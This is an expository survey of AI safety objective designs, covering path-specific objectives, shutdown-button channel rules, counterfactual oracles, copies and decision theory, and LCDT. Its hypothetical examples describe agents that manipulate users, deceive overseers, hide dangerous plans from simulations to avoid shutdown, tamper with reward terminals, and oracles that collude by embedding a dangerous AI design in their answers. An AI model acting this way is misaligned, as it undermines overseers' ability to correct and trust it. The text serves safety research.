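A system that recommends posts influences its users whatever it recommends. Its designers can't remove that influence, but they can write an objective that gives the system no credit for it. Such an objective counts an action's effects along some causal paths but not along those that run through the user.

### Ignoring one channel

Jessica Taylor, who devised the three-sided die for shutdown buttons, worked out an early version with Chris Olah in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Their agent takes an action that affects an outcome C both directly and through a channel B, such as a shutdown button. While the agent follows policy d, an alternative policy d′ gets the score

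```
v(d′; d) = E[U(C)]

where  A  is drawn from d,   and B from P(B | do(A))
       A′ is drawn from d′,  and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B))
```

The objective scores each alternative to the current policy d by letting d determine the channel and the alternative determine everything else. The agent may follow d only if no alternative scores higher than d itself. If the agent can choose at random, such a policy always exists, for the same reason that games have equilibria.

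In their example, the agent has four actions:

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | people press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. Under the channel rule, no single action is acceptable. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button pressed it would do better to shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would do better to make paperclips. The only acceptable policy is to make paperclips or shut down with equal probability. Both actions then score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

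So the agent has no reason to interfere with the button, but its actual utility is always 0 because it shuts down when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips when someone does.

The rule also makes the agent ignore warnings. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. A paperclip is worth 6 if someone presses the button, and a staple is worth 5 if nobody does. Following the coin would score 5.5 on average. But the rule draws the state of the button separately from the coin, so whatever the coin shows, a paperclip scores 3, a staple scores 2.5, and the agent makes a paperclip.

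Armstrong's post *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a simpler rule. A fixed default policy determines the channel, so the agent no longer has to randomise. Taylor replied that the default may be nothing like the agent's real behaviour. If the default is to act at random, and people would never press the button on an agent that did so, the real agent will be certain that the button is up and won't check it. A later comment adds that Armstrong's formula conditions on the channel instead of intervening on it, which brings back the lottery ticket problem.

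### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. It divides the state of the world into an ordinary part, S, and a delicate part, Z, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are delicate, since it may be wrong for designers to rank beliefs at all. The market price of an asset is also delicate, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

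The agent maximises

E[U_{a, Z_ā}]

where a is the action under evaluation, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed from ā. This is a nested counterfactual, because it contains one supposition inside another. To calculate it in a simulator, one runs the model with ā, records what happens to Z, and then runs the model again with a and the same random events, using the recorded Z wherever something depends on the delicate state.

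Suppose a site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves the first time they don't click. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if they do, they become a panda enthusiast and click on every other panda post.

| Expected clicks | Cats | Pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| Path-specific objective, with cats as the default | 0.97 | 0.66 |

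In the second row, the user's opinion of pandas stays as it would have been after cat posts, so each panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click. The expected total is 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ = 0.66, and the system shows cats.

The proof that the path-specific objective removes the control incentive over Z uses the graphical criterion. An agent can have this incentive only if a directed path runs from its decision through Z to utility. Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow from an action or the ordinary state into a later delicate state, so no path from the decision reaches Z. Maximising the path-specific objective in the real world gives the same behaviour as maximising ordinary utility in this cut model, so the agent has the same incentives as it would there, with none over Z.

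An impact penalty would give the agent a reason to keep opinions close to a baseline, and perhaps to stop other people from changing them. The path-specific objective gives it no reason to change opinions or to preserve them.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is standing on the short way, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short way.

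The standard agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and its default is the person's current position. The objective therefore still counts the path as blocked after a push, so the agent takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the default is that they are in the river, so the agent takes the short way and gets 10.

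The researchers also made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for pushing, it averaged 0.9, while the standard agent got −1. An agent that refused to take the short way after an accident would have scored below 0.9.

The path-specific agent wouldn't give up anything to warn the person about a loose plank, or to pull them out afterwards, because the objective gives it no credit for any effect on where the person is.

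### Three ways to set the default

The choice of default resembles the choice of baseline for an impact penalty. Consider an app that teaches Spanish, with the learner's knowledge as the delicate state:

| Default | Knowledge the objective assumes in week ten | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted policy | what a standard course would have taught | a simulator of learners and lessons |
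| A rule for the state | what learners usually know by then | a reliable forecast |
| A fixed state | what the learner knows today | a record of today, and little natural change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled of the three methods and treat the other two as approximations. A fixed state would be a poor choice for this app because it would plan week ten's lessons for someone who still knew no Spanish. Whichever method the designers use, the default must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, because such a dependence would restore the causal path they meant to remove.

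The researchers compared all three in a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of neural networks chose articles for a sample of users. Clicking made users more likely to return, and seeing a type of article made them more interested in it. Every ten steps, copies of the networks with the best scores replaced those with the worst. This selection rewarded networks that had made users easier to predict. In the path-specific versions, the researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as ordinary, since winning loyalty through good recommendations is fine.

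Across 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced preference drift, with similar accuracy and almost no effect on loyalty. The trusted policy, which here meant recommending at random, did slightly better than the other two. Each version added less than 15% to training time. Krueger's remedy, which moves the networks between groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the networks more accurate.

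None of the methods stopped the drift. Even completely random recommendations changed users' preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

### Earlier methods in the same terms

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older proposals make the same kind of cut:

| Method | Delicate state | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Channel rule | the chosen channel | what the agent's own policy produces |
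| Decoupled approval | the process that generates the reward | a separate draw from the same policy |
| Counterfactual reward | the reward function | a safe policy |
| Current reward function | the reward function | fixed as it is now |
| Frozen model of preferences | the user's opinions | fixed as they were |
| Moving systems between users | the users' preferences | what happened with another system |

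The frozen model comes from Everitt and colleagues, who proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would get if its users still held their original opinions. The last method only weakens the incentive, because a system eventually returns to users it has already influenced.

*MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues, leaves everything after the current step out of the objective. They warn that an agent with this objective won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. They didn't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, because the risks from those systems were limited.

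In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds agents from two diagrams. The first, the learning world, describes what really happens and what the agent learns from it. The second, the planning world, is a model the designers deliberately make inaccurate. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. To make the agent indifferent to something, the designers delete or reroute the arrows that connect it to reward.

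For example, suppose people can send an agent a new reward function through a terminal. In each step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000. If each step's reward depends on the function the terminal is sending at that time, the agent enters the new function, and it would fight people for even a 1% chance of doing so. In Holtman's planning world, the terminal's current function scores every future step. Tampering gains nothing there and loses 10 paperclips, so the agent makes paperclips.

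This is the agent from the previous section that judges the future by its current reward function and plans as if that function won't change. Holtman adds that it behaves exactly like an agent he built a year earlier with compensating rewards. The diagram makes it easy to see why the agent doesn't tamper, whereas showing this for the earlier version took a long proof.

### Influence without an incentive

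An agent with no control incentive over opinions can still change them. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2021 that it may change them in the same way as an agent with the incentive.

Their example is a system that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns money when the players buy weapons. A sword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. If a new player loses to someone with the mace, they overrate it and buy one. The designers therefore score each match by what the player would buy if their ranking of the weapons hadn't changed. But players who face the mace also learn how to use it. Suppose the sword costs 5 and the mace 20:

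| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | sword | equal | 5 |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | 20 |
| Mace, with the ranking held fixed | mace | equal | never observed |

The objective depends on the third row, which never occurs in the data. A model that predicts purchases from rankings gives 5 for that row, and the design works. A model that predicts them from skills fits the data equally well but gives 20, so the system keeps choosing opponents with maces. With more data, the third row might occur a few times, perhaps because an artist bought the mace for its looks and ignored its power. The system would then choose opponents for all its players based on what a few unusual people did.

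The researchers who defined control incentives agreed that side effects were still possible, and renamed the concept "instrumental control incentives" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

Holtman replied that the design had never been guaranteed to stop the agent from influencing rankings. If the designers also object to its influence on skills, they can hold those fixed too. But each variable they add makes the agent less able to pursue its goal, and if they add enough of them, they might as well choose opponents at random.

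Part of the objection concerns the data. A correct causal model would fill in the third row, and if rankings alone drive purchases, the answer is 5. If players instead buy the weapon they have learned to use, the answer is 20. The agent then has a legitimate reason to choose opponents with maces, but players still overrate the mace. Armstrong's approach to shutdown uses random signal failures, which avoid this problem because nothing else in the world is correlated with them.

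Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable as well, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble at random. In the ice-cream example, suppose the agent can also take a cycle path worth 2, where it can't avoid knocking the person into the river. The agent has no incentive to cause the fall, because the fall doesn't help it, but it still takes the cycle path because 2 is more than 1.

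One example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is more plausible for isolated systems, such as the code that computes a reward, and for beliefs that already withstand competing attempts at persuasion. They also point out that beliefs could be unstable because the posts that best suit someone's present outlook may be the ones that radicalise them. The system would then radicalise people just by recommending the posts that suit them best.

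Removing one causal path from the objective also leaves the incentives that run along other paths. Holtman's agent is indifferent to the signal from its terminal, but it may still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. He suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier-to-get source of metal nearby. A similar agent that plans as if its stop button did nothing could still find that threatening people increases paperclip production, and that threats work better once those people can't reach the button. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive, and his design doesn't remove it.

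### Deception

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two small games. In the first, an army is strong 90% of the time. It defends or retreats, and an enemy that sees this choice decides whether to attack. The army gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which means retreating if it is weak. The enemy's best response is to attack only an army that retreats, so a weak army defends to appear strong and gets 2 instead of 1. When the researchers left the path from the army's action to the enemy's decision out of the objective, retreating was worth 1 more to a weak army than defending, and the trained agent was honest.

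In the second game, an agent knows a number and usually earns utility only if another player guesses it, but in one round out of ten it can earn more by misleading them. The agent's actions affect its utility only through the other player, so when the objective left out those paths, all its actions were equally good and it learned nothing. A path-specific objective removes the motive to inform or teach someone along with the motive to deceive them.

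As an alternative, the researchers checked each new policy for deception and rejected those that failed. This produced the best honest policy in both games, but it required starting from a safe policy and checking every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has the same kind of path through that outcome. Cutting the path therefore also removes the intention, although the agent may still cause the outcome.

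### What experiments can measure

Designers who use a path-specific objective outside a simulator have to estimate it from data, which is often possible with a single step. Suppose a dramatic headline makes 80% of readers anxious and a plain one makes 20% anxious. Anxious readers click on the dramatic headline 50% of the time and calm readers 10%. For the plain headline, the figures are 40% and 20%.

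| | Dramatic | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24 |
| Anxiety as under the plain headline | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.24 |

In *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) prove that this calculation is correct if nothing hidden influences both anxiety and clicking. That assumption can't be checked from the data. They also give an algorithm that finds the best action in close to the fewest possible trials, and evaluate it on a large advertising dataset.

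Medical researchers use similar objectives to choose treatments. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) describes a 2018 study of HIV drugs in which researchers chose each patient's treatment as if the patient would take it as regularly as they would take a reference drug.

Over several steps, experiments usually can't determine the objective's value. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the exact condition for models without hidden common causes. Experiments can't identify the effect if and only if there is some variable W with

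- an included path from the action to W,
- an included path from W to the outcome, and
- an excluded path from W to the outcome.

W is called a recanting witness because it has to respond as if the agent took one action along the included path and a different action along the excluded path.

Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness. AZT can also cause headaches, which people treat with painkillers. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so experiments can identify how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it.

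With several steps, the ordinary state is usually a recanting witness. In a recommender, for instance, whether a user stays on the site affects their clicks directly and also through their later interests. Suppose users become interested in a topic only if they stay, and click only if they both stay and are interested. Interest is the delicate state. Experiments show that two users in three stay with the default posts and one in three with new posts. Two different populations fit these results:

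| Equally common kinds of user | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | stays only with new posts | stays with either |
| Second kind | stays only with default posts | stays only with default posts |
| Third kind | stays only with default posts | stays with neither |

Under the path-specific objective, a user clicks on the new posts only if they stay with the new posts and would also have stayed with the default ones. Nobody in the first population would stay with both, so the new posts are worth 0 there. In the second population they are worth 1/3. Another set of posts worth 0.2 would therefore be better than the new posts in the first population and worse in the second. No experiment can determine which population is real, because nobody can show the same user both sets of posts for the first time.

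A simulator avoids this problem by running the same user twice. Without one, designers need a further assumption, such as that the two responses are independent. That assumption gives 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which is wrong for both populations. Avin and colleagues note that in linear models one can identify the effect even with a recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) defines such effects without nested counterfactuals, in a form that future randomised trials could test. It also proves that this approach closely matches the nested-counterfactual one except where there is a recanting witness.

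A wrong estimate can make the agent choose the wrong posts, but it doesn't bring back the control incentive as long as the default doesn't depend on the agent's action.

### Utilities over outcomes that didn't happen

A path-specific objective depends on what would happen under two different actions. Statisticians have recently studied a wider class of objectives, in which the utility of a decision depends on both its actual outcome and the outcomes the alternatives would have had. For example, a doctor might consider causing a death worse than failing to prevent one.

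Some critics think these utilities are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil give the example of someone who has to play Russian roulette with one of two guns, which kill with probabilities of 1/6 and 1/7. The utility is 1 if they choose the first gun and survive when the second would have killed them, 0.5 if they choose the second and survive when the first would have killed them, and 0 otherwise. If the two results are independent, choosing the first gun is worth 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and choosing the second is worth 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so the person chooses the first gun even though it is more likely to kill them.

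Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers are reasonable in other settings. Suppose a judge can release people or demand bail, and success means no rearrest. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it may choose release, even though bail has a slightly higher success rate.

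They also prove that maximising such a utility satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that an "outcome" includes what would have happened under every option. If it includes only what actually happens, the same preferences can violate the axioms and can even be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Designers can therefore use these objectives consistently, but satisfying the axioms doesn't establish that a particular objective is sensible.

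Estimating these utilities is often impossible for the same reason as in the recommender. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, data can identify the expected value if and only if the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of one option. The roulette utility isn't of this form. If everyone who would survive the first gun would also survive the second, choosing the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. The person then chooses the safer gun, although each gun still kills as often as before.

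## Objectives when copies or predictions of the system exist

In most of the examples so far, nobody copied or predicted the agent, so intervening on its action gave the same numbers as supposing that its program had a different output. But companies run many copies of one AI model at once, and developers test a model before they deploy it, so the two methods can give different numbers.

### One hundred copies

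Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a program, each controlling a small factory. A copy gets a reward of 1 for running its factory, which releases one unit of waste into a lake. If the total reaches 50 units, the fish die. The designers add an impact penalty that subtracts 10 from a copy's reward if the fish are dead but would have lived if that copy had kept its factory idle.

If the baseline changes only one copy's action to "idle", the other 99 units of waste still reach the lake and the fish still die. Each copy's penalty is therefore zero, although together the copies kill the fish. If the baseline instead assumes that the shared program had output "idle", every copy idles and no waste reaches the lake, so each copy gets the full penalty. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) describes the same problem in ethics, where one person's plastic bags may do no harm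 but millions of people's do.

Changing the baseline isn't enough, because the copies also need a decision rule that takes account of each other. Suppose each copy expects the others to run:

| | Baseline: this copy idles | Baseline: the program outputs "idle" |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision rule | run 1, idle 0: runs | run −9, idle −10: runs |
| Logical decision rule | run 1, idle 0: runs | run −9, idle 0: idles |

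In the second column, a causal agent gets the penalty even if it idles, because the other 99 copies kill the fish anyway, so it does better to act and earn 1. The logical agent decides as if it were choosing for all 100 copies. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly claim that functional decision theorists can form successful voting coalitions in elections.

Conditioning gives the same answer as the logical counterfactual here, because exact copies act alike, so if one is idle, the rest are too. But if unrelated factories stopped only during a shared power cut, conditioning on one being idle would also imply that the others were idle.

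If the designers have a list of the copies, they can avoid logical counterfactuals. They can define the baseline by an ordinary intervention on all 100 factories and have one controller decide for all of them.

The logical baseline also has problems. Running every factory may be worthwhile, since it earns 100 and causes a loss of 10, but each copy compares only its own earnings of 1 with the full loss. Crediting each copy with everyone's earnings would correct this. A harder problem arises if the factories use three different programs, with 34, 33 and 33 copies. Idling any one program leaves at least 66 units in the lake, so the penalty is zero again. The penalty therefore depends on whether slightly different versions count as the same program, and there is no standard rule for deciding that.

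### A shutdown decision based on a simulation

Suppose the operators simulate an agent overnight, giving it the same information the real agent will have in the morning. If the simulated agent takes a forbidden shortcut, they schedule a shutdown of the real agent for the evening. If it doesn't, they leave the real agent running. One time in ten, they make the opposite decision by mistake. As before, normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, and the shortcut adds 1.

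| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 5.6 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Intervention, if shutdown has a chance of 0.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Logical counterfactual | 5.6 | 9.4 |

Under intervention, the agent can't influence the shutdown, because the operators decided before it acted. It therefore takes the shortcut, unless it thinks it might be the simulation. Under the logical counterfactual, its program's output determines what the simulation does, and so influences the shutdown. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether an agent will cooperate with them.

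The logical agent behaves better here, but only because it has a reason to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, it would hide a dangerous plan from the simulation and postpone it to a situation the operators don't simulate.

This also affects the test for control incentives. In the ordinary diagram, no path leads from the agent's physical act to the schedule, so the agent can't have a control incentive over it. If the diagram includes the program's output, a path leads from that output through the simulation to the schedule. MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier work analysed causal agents, and that agents with other decision theories will have different incentives.

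An objective evaluated as if the operators hadn't scheduled a shutdown avoids the problem under all three decision rules. Taking the shortcut is then worth 11 and not taking it is worth 10, whatever happens in the simulation. The agent therefore takes the shortcut in the simulation too, and the operators find out about it.

### What each decision theory changes

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two choices. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes in a physical causal model, or intervenes in a logical one. The second is whether it does this for its present act, given what it has observed, or for its whole policy, without updating on the observation. They call the policy approach "updateless".

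The comparison covers three problems. The first is Newcomb's problem. In the second, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large-prize box only if it predicts that the person would take only that box after seeing it full. In the third, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

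| What the agent supposes | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its act | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Intervenes on its act | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Logical counterfactual on its act | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Conditions on its policy | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Intervenes on its policy | one box | one box | defect |
| Logical counterfactual on its policy | one box | one box | cooperate |

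The last row shows functional decision theory. With transparent boxes, an agent that takes both whenever it sees the million can expect $11,000, because the predictor seldom puts the million in its box. An agent that takes only the million-dollar box when it sees the million can expect $990,010.

Choosing a policy is therefore enough to solve both versions of Newcomb's problem, even with ordinary causation. An intervention on a policy and a logical counterfactual give different answers only in the twin problem. The 100 factories are like the twin problem, because changing one copy's policy has no physical effect on the other 99.

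The approaches also need different evidence. We can estimate the effects of acts or policies by randomly assigning them to similar agents. Conditioning requires only observations of such agents. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of a logical intervention from observation and experiment.

They suggest that conditioning on the policy is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined. I'd be cautious about using it in an objective. In case B of the inspection example, a training feature influences both the policy and the act, so conditioning on the policy still credits the agent with a grant it can't affect.

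### Why logical counterfactuals have no accepted definition

If a program outputs "run", it is mathematically false that it outputs "idle". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so "if the program outputs 'idle', the fish live" and "if the program outputs 'idle', the fish die" are both true. Under a useful definition of logical counterfactuals, one must be true and the other false.

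One approach is to edit every place where the computation occurs. A commenter on Armstrong's post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* imagines a simulated world where every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives 7. The maths books in that world would also give a different count of the 7s among the early digits. This makes intuitive sense, but the commenter admits that formally specifying what counts as a computation might be hard. The specification would have to separate programs that compute the digit from programs that compute something else that depends on it.

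Another approach is to let the agent prove what each action would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this fails in the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Conditioning fails if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, so suppose it uses this procedure instead:

```
Search for a proof of:
    "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y"
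If a proof has x > y, take the $5
Otherwise, take the $10
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
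3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true, because its first part is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own logic can establish this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove P.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Neither more thought nor experience corrects the mistake, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it pays.

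One repair makes the agent defy any proof about its own action, so if it proved it would take the $5, it would take the $10. But such agents still face the Troll Bridge problem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes. A troll destroys a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. By an argument like the one above, the agent proves that crossing would show its logic to be inconsistent and the troll would destroy the bridge, so it doesn't cross, even though the bridge is safe.

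The paper discusses a remedy in which the agent stops deriving counterfactuals from conditional statements. The agent can then follow the proof as hypothetical reasoning and still judge that it would cross safely. But it needs another way to determine what would happen, which the remedy doesn't provide.

### Counterfactual oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If people act on its answers, an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to give answers that make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the reward

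R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity people ask about and o is the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if a rare random event E keeps the answer unread, and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the highest average score when o is the expected value of F.

Usually E doesn't occur. The oracle then gets no reward, and its operators switch it off before they read the answer. If E occurs, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Nobody has read the answer whenever it is scored, so it can't have influenced F, and the oracle does best to report E[F | E]. Conditioning on E is equivalent to intervening on it, as with the random signal failures used for shutdown.

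*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram in which the actual world doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. In Holtman's version, answers go unread only in the oracle's planning world, so people can read every real answer. However, the oracle then needs a good model of what would happen if they didn't.

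Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on read predictions would predict 10.5 for that company, the only figure that comes true when people read it.

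Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption that nobody reads the oracle's answer becomes false as soon as someone does, so an investor who wants to know the actual profit gets the wrong number. But asking for an answer that stays true after publication may let the oracle choose between more than one true answer. In one of Heitzig's examples, a start-up's chance of success becomes 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9.

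Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead. This must be the smallest set that contains exactly the results people could bring about by adopting any part of it as their forecast, so the oracle has no choice about what to report. In a version restricted to intervals, the answer for the company would run from 6 to 10.5. The method assumes that the oracle can predict how people would react to every possible answer, including a refusal to answer.

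### Separate runs of an oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle when the first one's answer goes unread. Suppose two oracles predict the company's profit, and independent random events each keep one answer unread 1% of the time. When the first oracle's answer goes unread, people almost always read the second's. If both give the same answer x and people react to it as before, then

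x = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6x), so x ≈ 10.4.

Both oracles now give almost the same figure as the self-fulfilling one, although neither gains by influencing anyone. Using one random event for both answers brings x back to 6. A logical counterfactual proposed by a commenter on Armstrong's post, in which the oracle supposes that its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs, also brings x back to 6.

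Armstrong worries in that post that two oracles could deliberately cooperate, each including in its answer the design of a dangerous AI that would give the other the highest possible reward. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 when it goes unread. Including the design in the last few digits makes the answer less accurate and lowers that score by 0.1. If people read the design and build the AI, the AI raises the other run's score to 10.

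| Decision rule | Honest answer | Answer with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, expecting the other run to be honest | 1 | 0.9 |
| Logical | 1 | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 − 0.1 = 9.81 |

A run earns a score only when its own answer goes unread, so including the design in that answer can't raise its score. A causal agent therefore leaves the design out. A logical agent supposes that both runs include it, in which case each run benefits when people read the other's answer.

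A shared random event removes the gain, because the other answer then goes unread as well. But the oracle has to know that the event is shared. With these numbers, it would include the design if it assigned more than about a 1.1% probability to another run having a separate event. Causal reasoning doesn't fully protect against this either, because the dangerous AI could reward only oracles that had included the design, and a causal oracle that expected this would include it.

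Armstrong adds that oracles won't automatically behave like this. Whether they do depends on their incentives, decision theories and the security around them. MacDermott and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety proposals in which AI systems police one another, because systems using some decision theories could collude against their overseers.

### Joint scoring rules

A different remedy lets people read every prediction but makes the predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers people who ask what would happen under each action and then choose one. A single predictor can gain by steering them towards the action whose result is easier to predict.

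Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both probabilities accurately, people choose the first action and its expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports 0.2 for the first action, people choose the second and its expected score is −0.56. To maximize its score, the predictor therefore misreports the first probability, and people take the worse action.

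Hudson's rule subtracts the average score of the other predictors:

S_i = s(p_i, q) − average of s(p_j, q) over the other predictors j

Here p_i is predictor i's forecast for the chosen action, q is the true distribution of outcomes, and s is an ordinary scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. With two predictors, each gets its own score minus the other's. Making the world more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from doing it.

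Suppose both predictors tell the lie above. People choose the second action and both predictors get 0. If one predictor switches to the truth, people who act on the more favourable forecast choose the first action. The honest predictor then gets about 0.22 and the liar gets about −0.22. Hudson proves that, with at least two predictors who know the true probabilities, people who choose this way take the best action in every equilibrium, and that only zero-sum competition achieves this. In a toy experiment, a model that had already learned to manipulate stopped doing so after it was trained with the zero-sum rule.

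Two runs can't both profit from a deal under this rule, because their scores always add up to zero. However, the proof assumes that each predictor can change its forecast while the others stay the same. If exact copies reason logically, each supposes that all the forecasts change together. Every forecast, honest or not, then scores 0, so even a slight outside benefit could determine what they forecast. This is a reason to have different models compete.

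### An agent that assumes it can't influence other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Evan Hubinger and Adam Shimi, 2021) proposes another way to prevent manipulation. An LCDT agent starts with a causal graph that marks which nodes are agents' decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last arrow in every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It replaces the missing input with its prior expectation of how it would act, so in the edited graph other agents' choices stay the same whatever it does. Holtman commented that counterfactual oracles break the first link in the causal chain to people's decisions, while LCDT breaks the last.

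LCDT was meant to prevent deception, which works by changing what someone else decides. In one of the post's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or in deployment. Defecting earns 1 in training and ends the run, but earns 4 in deployment. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to cooperate until it reaches deployment. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in impressing the overseer, so it defects at once and the developers can correct it.

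The same assumption makes the agent useless for many tasks. It wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. Hubinger and Shimi mainly wanted to use it to imitate other systems, such as a person who can consult simulated copies of themselves.

Commenters raised several other objections:

- If the agent burns someone's kite, it still expects them to fly the kite as often as before. Its model then combines a kite that no longer exists with a person who is flying it. Hubinger accepts this, because the inconsistency appears only while the agent is choosing and doesn't affect what it learns.
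- The agent can swap the wires behind two buttons. The person presses the same button as before but gets the opposite result. Shimi replies that the agent would have no reason to hide this.
- The agent would accept terrible effects on people for a tiny gain, if those effects depend on how people respond. Hubinger answers that LCDT is meant to make such faults visible in training, where developers can correct them.
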